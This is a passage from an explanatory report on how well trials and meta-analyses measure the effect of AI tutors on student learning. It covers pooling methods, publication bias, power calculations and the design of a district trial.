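Contractor and Reyes count each study once, so they first averaged the results within each study, giving more weight to the more precise results. For the Turkish trial, this combines −0.19 SD for GPT Base and −0.01 SD for GPT Tutor into about −0.06 SD, which doesn't match the effect of either tutor.

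They then took a random-effects mean, which allows for the possibility that the true effect differs from study to study:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

average = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects. Researchers estimate it from how much more the results vary than they would by chance. The published effects and sample sizes imply that τ is roughly 0.17 SD.

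The value of τ greatly changes how much each study counts. The Turkish trial's combined result has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, and the Cypriot study's is about 0.24 SD. The Turkish trial would get 36 times as much weight as the Cypriot study if τ were zero, but it gets less than three times as much with τ at 0.17. The average over all 14 studies would be about 0.10 SD if τ were zero, so roughly half of the 0.19 comes from giving small studies more weight. That is reasonable if each study estimates the effect of a different kind of tutoring, but it is a problem if journals published only the small studies with good results.

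The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 describes the average, and it would shrink with every new study even if the tools differed as much as ever. A school needs the range for the next tool, which also has to include the differences between tools:

0.19 ± 2 × √(0.17² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.19 ± 0.36

The plausible range for the next true effect therefore runs from about −0.17 to +0.55 SD. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one new tool in seven would lower scores. This range applies only if the next tool resembles the 14 in the pool, and a school often knows that it doesn't. In the engineering experiment by Hou and colleagues, the same assistant helped far more with a sequence of prompts than without one. The pooled average of 0.19 SD would not help someone choose between those two versions.

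### Looser rules and larger averages

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports an average effect of 0.50 SD (interval 0.37 to 0.63) from 36 studies of university students. It included studies without random assignment if they had a comparison group, and it did not require an unassisted test. Of the 132 effects, 88 came from scales on which students rated themselves, and only 20 came from standardized tests. Many of the effects concerned motivation, confidence or critical thinking.

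The standardized tests produced a slightly higher average (0.55 SD against 0.51), so the self-ratings don't seem to explain why the overall average is high. The category closest to learning, which includes exam and writing scores, had an average of 0.36 SD (interval 0.12 to 0.61). That interval overlaps with Contractor and Reyes's, so the two analyses may be closer on exam results than their headline figures suggest.

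Fan, Ke and colleagues also conclude that AI helps most in collaborative learning, where the average effect was 1.03 SD, but that average comes from only 11 effects. Teaching method was the only one of seven study features with a statistically significant influence, and if none of the seven mattered, at least one would still reach significance about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷).

Other researchers have found worse problems in this literature. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study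 sessions. A journal has since retracted one of the 39 meta-analyses.

O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education were specifically for research on its benefits, which discourages researchers from submitting null results. Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, examined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* quotes their view that AI may well help learning but the existing evidence cannot support concrete recommendations.

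Better statistics would not make every average useful. Barshay quotes another critic of these studies, the meta-analysis expert Beth Tipton, who compares pooling all uses of AI to asking whether mathematics education is effective, when the answer depends on how someone teaches it. A narrower question helps, but the average can still change quickly. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) keep a running meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning. The first version, in January 2026, had 15 studies and an average of 0.31 SD. Fan cites a later figure of 0.42, and by the fifth version, with 34 studies, the average was 0.57.

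### Stanford's two reviews

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) described the strongest studies without averaging their results. They searched more than 800 papers relevant to primary and secondary schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in an American school.

In an update that Stanford's AI Hub for Education published on 10 November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues screened 868 newer papers, of which 201 were randomized trials or close substitutes. A language model chose 97 papers for people to read, and 32 met the standard, bringing the collection to 52 studies. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools. The model may have screened out some good studies, and most of the studies in the collection are preprints, so the count is probably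 too low.

The conclusions changed along with the count. In March, Fesler and colleagues wrote that tools with guardrails, such as tutors that reason step by step and withhold the answer, "show more promise" than general-purpose ones. By November, Walker and colleagues had found that educational tools do not always outperform general chatbots, and that a tool's features and the support around it may matter more than its type. They now put more weight on whether students use AI to understand material or to produce work for them. The change was partly due to the results from Middlebury, where students learned more with an ordinary chatbot.

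The advice on AI support for teaching staff also became more cautious. The March review reported that this support particularly helped weaker tutors, but the update added the Turkish trial in which a general tool for teachers lowered achievement among the students of lower-performing teachers. Neither review found evidence on whether gains last for months or years.

The emphasis changed within eight months, as one would expect from 20 studies of very different tools. That is a reason not to base a ten-year policy on the November conclusions. School districts are making large decisions anyway. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students.

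### How many students a trial needs

Suppose a district wants to know whether a guarded tutor improves eighth-graders' algebra over one term. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the tutor really has the effect they expect. If they assign students individually, they need:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

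A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that size, about half of all trials would miss the threshold by chance, so researchers add another 0.84 to reduce that share to 20 percent. The formula squares the sum, doubles it because chance affects the averages of both groups, and divides by the square of the effect size. For an effect of 0.19 SD, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0361, or about 435 students per group.

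The district would probably assign whole classes, which requires more students because classmates' scores are correlated. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes and not within them. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, the number of students grows by a factor of:

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

That makes about 2,000 students, or 80 classes, in each group.

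| True effect | Students per group, assigned individually | Students per group, assigned by class | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 7,220 | 289 |
| 0.19 SD | 435 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 0.30 SD | 174 | 800 | 32 |

For the Sierra Leone trial, which had 48 classrooms with about 30 tested students each, these formulas give a standard error of about 0.12 SD, which matches the value implied by the published range. A trial of that size has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about a third of a standard deviation or larger.

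Larger classes would help little. Even if every class had thousands of students, the district would need at least 65 classes per group (435 × 0.15). If it tested only ten randomly chosen students in each class, it would need 102 classes per group but only about half as many test papers. An algebra test before the trial would help far more. If scores on that test explained half of the variation in final scores, both within and between classes, 40 classes per group would be enough.

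The expected effect is the hardest number to choose. The pooled 0.19 SD comes partly from small studies that tested students immediately after a session, while the Tennessee trial found 0.06 SD a year on a broad test. Fan recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 SD and for samples in the thousands. The district could also start from the smallest effect that would change its decision. If a gain of 0.10 SD would justify buying a cheap tutor, a trial with 80 classes per group is too small, because it would detect that gain only about three times in ten.

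### Choices to make before the trial starts

The comparison group should get whatever the district would otherwise provide, such as workbooks. A district that wants to know what the AI itself contributes should instead give that group the same problems the AI group gets, with written solutions. Neither the Harvard physics trial nor the GRE study did this. Making both comparisons requires a third group, which adds 80 classes.

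Both groups should have the same scheduled time, or the district will credit the chatbot with the effect of extra lessons, as in the Nigerian trial. But fixing lesson time also hides any effect of AI on how long students study. The district could fix class time but let homework time vary and record it, so that the scores would still reflect any loss caused by rushed homework.

Nobody who built or sells the tutor should write the test, because effects tend to be much larger on tests written around a program than on broad state tests. The district's regular mathematics test would be independent, but a single term of algebra may barely affect scores on it. Sierra Leone had a sensible solution. An outside company wrote the test, with half of the questions on recent lessons and half on broader material. Students also have to take the test under supervision, or it may measure their performance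 with assistance.

A delayed test matters because the effect can grow, fade or change direction. Walker and colleagues found gains that persisted for three days to a week, which is short for a school subject. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 undergraduates. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The district could test its students at the end of the term and again two months later, before classes break up for the summer.

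Finally, the researchers should register the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding classes before they see any results. The trial at 19 universities shows why, since Li and colleagues had not registered their rule for excluding unsupervised exams. Registration also makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial. Accelerate, an American organization that commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools in the 2025–26 school year, has promised to publish a summary of each evaluation, "whether the findings are encouraging, disappointing, or inconclusive".

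### The tool assigned and the work people do

The district should also keep logs of what students type, because assigning a tool does not determine how anyone uses it. Fan uses a separate symbol for each part of the process:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The interface that researchers assign, such as one that gives answers, hints or feedback on an attempt |
| A | How the student and the AI then divide the thinking |
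| Y | The work produced with the AI |
| ΔK | The change in what the student can do without it |

A covers who plans the solution, who writes it, and who monitors, checks and corrects it. Students may act in ways the interface does not encourage, such as clicking through a tutor's hints without thinking or checking every line of a chatbot's full answer.

A trial that randomizes Z gives a sound estimate of how the interface affects ΔK, but not of how A affects it, because students choose how to use the interface they get. If those who check the tutor's work learn more, they may have been better students to begin with. Researchers can use the logs to check whether the interface changed the division of work, which helps to explain a null result. If students with the hint tutor did no more of the thinking than students with a general chatbot, the trial did not test the idea behind the tutor.

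Someone has to label those logs, and the labels can be wrong. In one of Fan's pilots, a program that classified job tasks by their leading verb agreed only moderately with human coders (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two people who read the full descriptions agreed much better (0.80). Fan also suggests checking whether the labels vary among students with the same tool. If everyone with hints gets one label and everyone with answers gets another, the labels only record which tool each student had.

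Researchers can test the division of work directly by keeping the interface fixed and randomizing how they ask students to use it. Gallegos's emails in Chile and the prompts in the engineering experiment were tested this way, and both raised later scores.

Fan calls the larger problem the stock–formation gap. AI companies' records mostly show skilled people applying expertise they already have (the stock) and don't show whether anyone is acquiring new expertise (formation). Experiments do measure formation, but those in Fan's review had at most about a thousand participants. Fan proposes linking students' chat records, with their consent, to supervised tests taken immediately, after a delay and on new problems.

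Such a study would have to be large. Another of Fan's pilots used the chat records and grades of 181 university students, too few to detect any plausible difference between types of user. The proposed study would also create a detailed record of how each student thinks and cheats, so Fan wants researchers, rather than the instructors who give the grades, to control the data.

### Comparison students who already use AI

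At Middlebury, proctors watched the comparison group, and only about 1 percent of those students reported using AI during the study session. Over a term of algebra homework, many students in the comparison classes will use a chatbot even if researchers tell them not to, which shrinks the measured effect.

Suppose AI raises users' scores by 0.19 SD, and 80 percent of one trial group and 60 percent of the other use it. The measured effect is 0.19 × 0.20, or 0.038 SD. The trial then needs 25 times as many students as it would if everyone in one group and no one in the other used AI. That is almost 11,000 per group, even if it randomizes students individually. A smaller trial would probably detect no effect, and a careless reader would conclude that AI makes no difference.

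One remedy is randomized encouragement. Researchers let everyone use AI but choose at random who gets a reminder, some training or a free account. Nobody has to enforce a ban, and the usual formula for the effect on users estimates the effect on students who used AI because of the encouragement. This works only if the encouragement changes scores through AI use alone, which would not be the case if, for example, a reminder email also told students to study.

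The sample-size calculation above still applies when a trial only encourages students to use AI. Gallegos's first emails raised use of the course chatbot by 11 percentage points. With that increase, detecting an effect of 0.19 SD on users would take about 36,000 students per group (435 ÷ 0.11²). Stronger encouragement, such as reserving class time for the tutor, would help more than emailing more students. So would encouraging a particular way of using AI instead of AI use in general, because students who already have a chatbot can still change how they use it.

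Researchers can also change the question by comparing the tutor with ordinary lessons plus students' usual AI, because the district's alternative to a guarded tutor in 2026 is often whatever chatbot students have on their phones. They could regularly ask students in both groups which tools they used. A result of zero would then mean that the tutor was no better than students' existing habits, though it would not show whether those habits helped.

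### Models that change before the results appear

*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford brief, warns that a tool tested today may look different by the time researchers publish the findings. The pool of 14 studies already has this problem. Some of its students used Codex, a programming model older than ChatGPT, and the GPT-4 tutor in its Turkish trial got about half of the practice problems wrong.

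It is less clear how quickly results about learning go out of date. Fan, Ke and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 SD in studies with GPT-3.5 and 0.33 SD in studies with the more capable GPT-4, a difference that chance could explain. This is weak evidence, because different studies used the two models and both are now old. But the result fits the fraction experiments, where an AI that had every correct solution still left people worse at solving problems alone. Students who copy answers get no more practice when the model makes fewer mistakes.

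Results about design should therefore last longer than results about products. If researchers give two groups the same model and vary only whether it offers hints or answers, the result is more likely to apply to next year's model than the result of comparing this year's tutor with no tutor. Researchers should also record which version each student used. If a company updates its model halfway through a term, random assignment still keeps the groups comparable, but the estimate becomes an average over two versions.

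The district could also spread its trial over four terms, with 20 new classes per group each term, using whichever model is current each term. This would provide the 80 classes per group that it needs. The trial would be much less useful for showing whether the effect had changed, because it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two terms only if that difference were more than half a standard deviation.

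When the model behind the tutor changes between trials, staff have to rely on simpler checks. They can rerun the term's algebra problems, count the errors and see whether the tutor still withholds answers when a student insists. A failure would be enough reason to stop using the new version. If the new version passes, the district's only evidence on whether students learn from it still comes from the trial of the old one.
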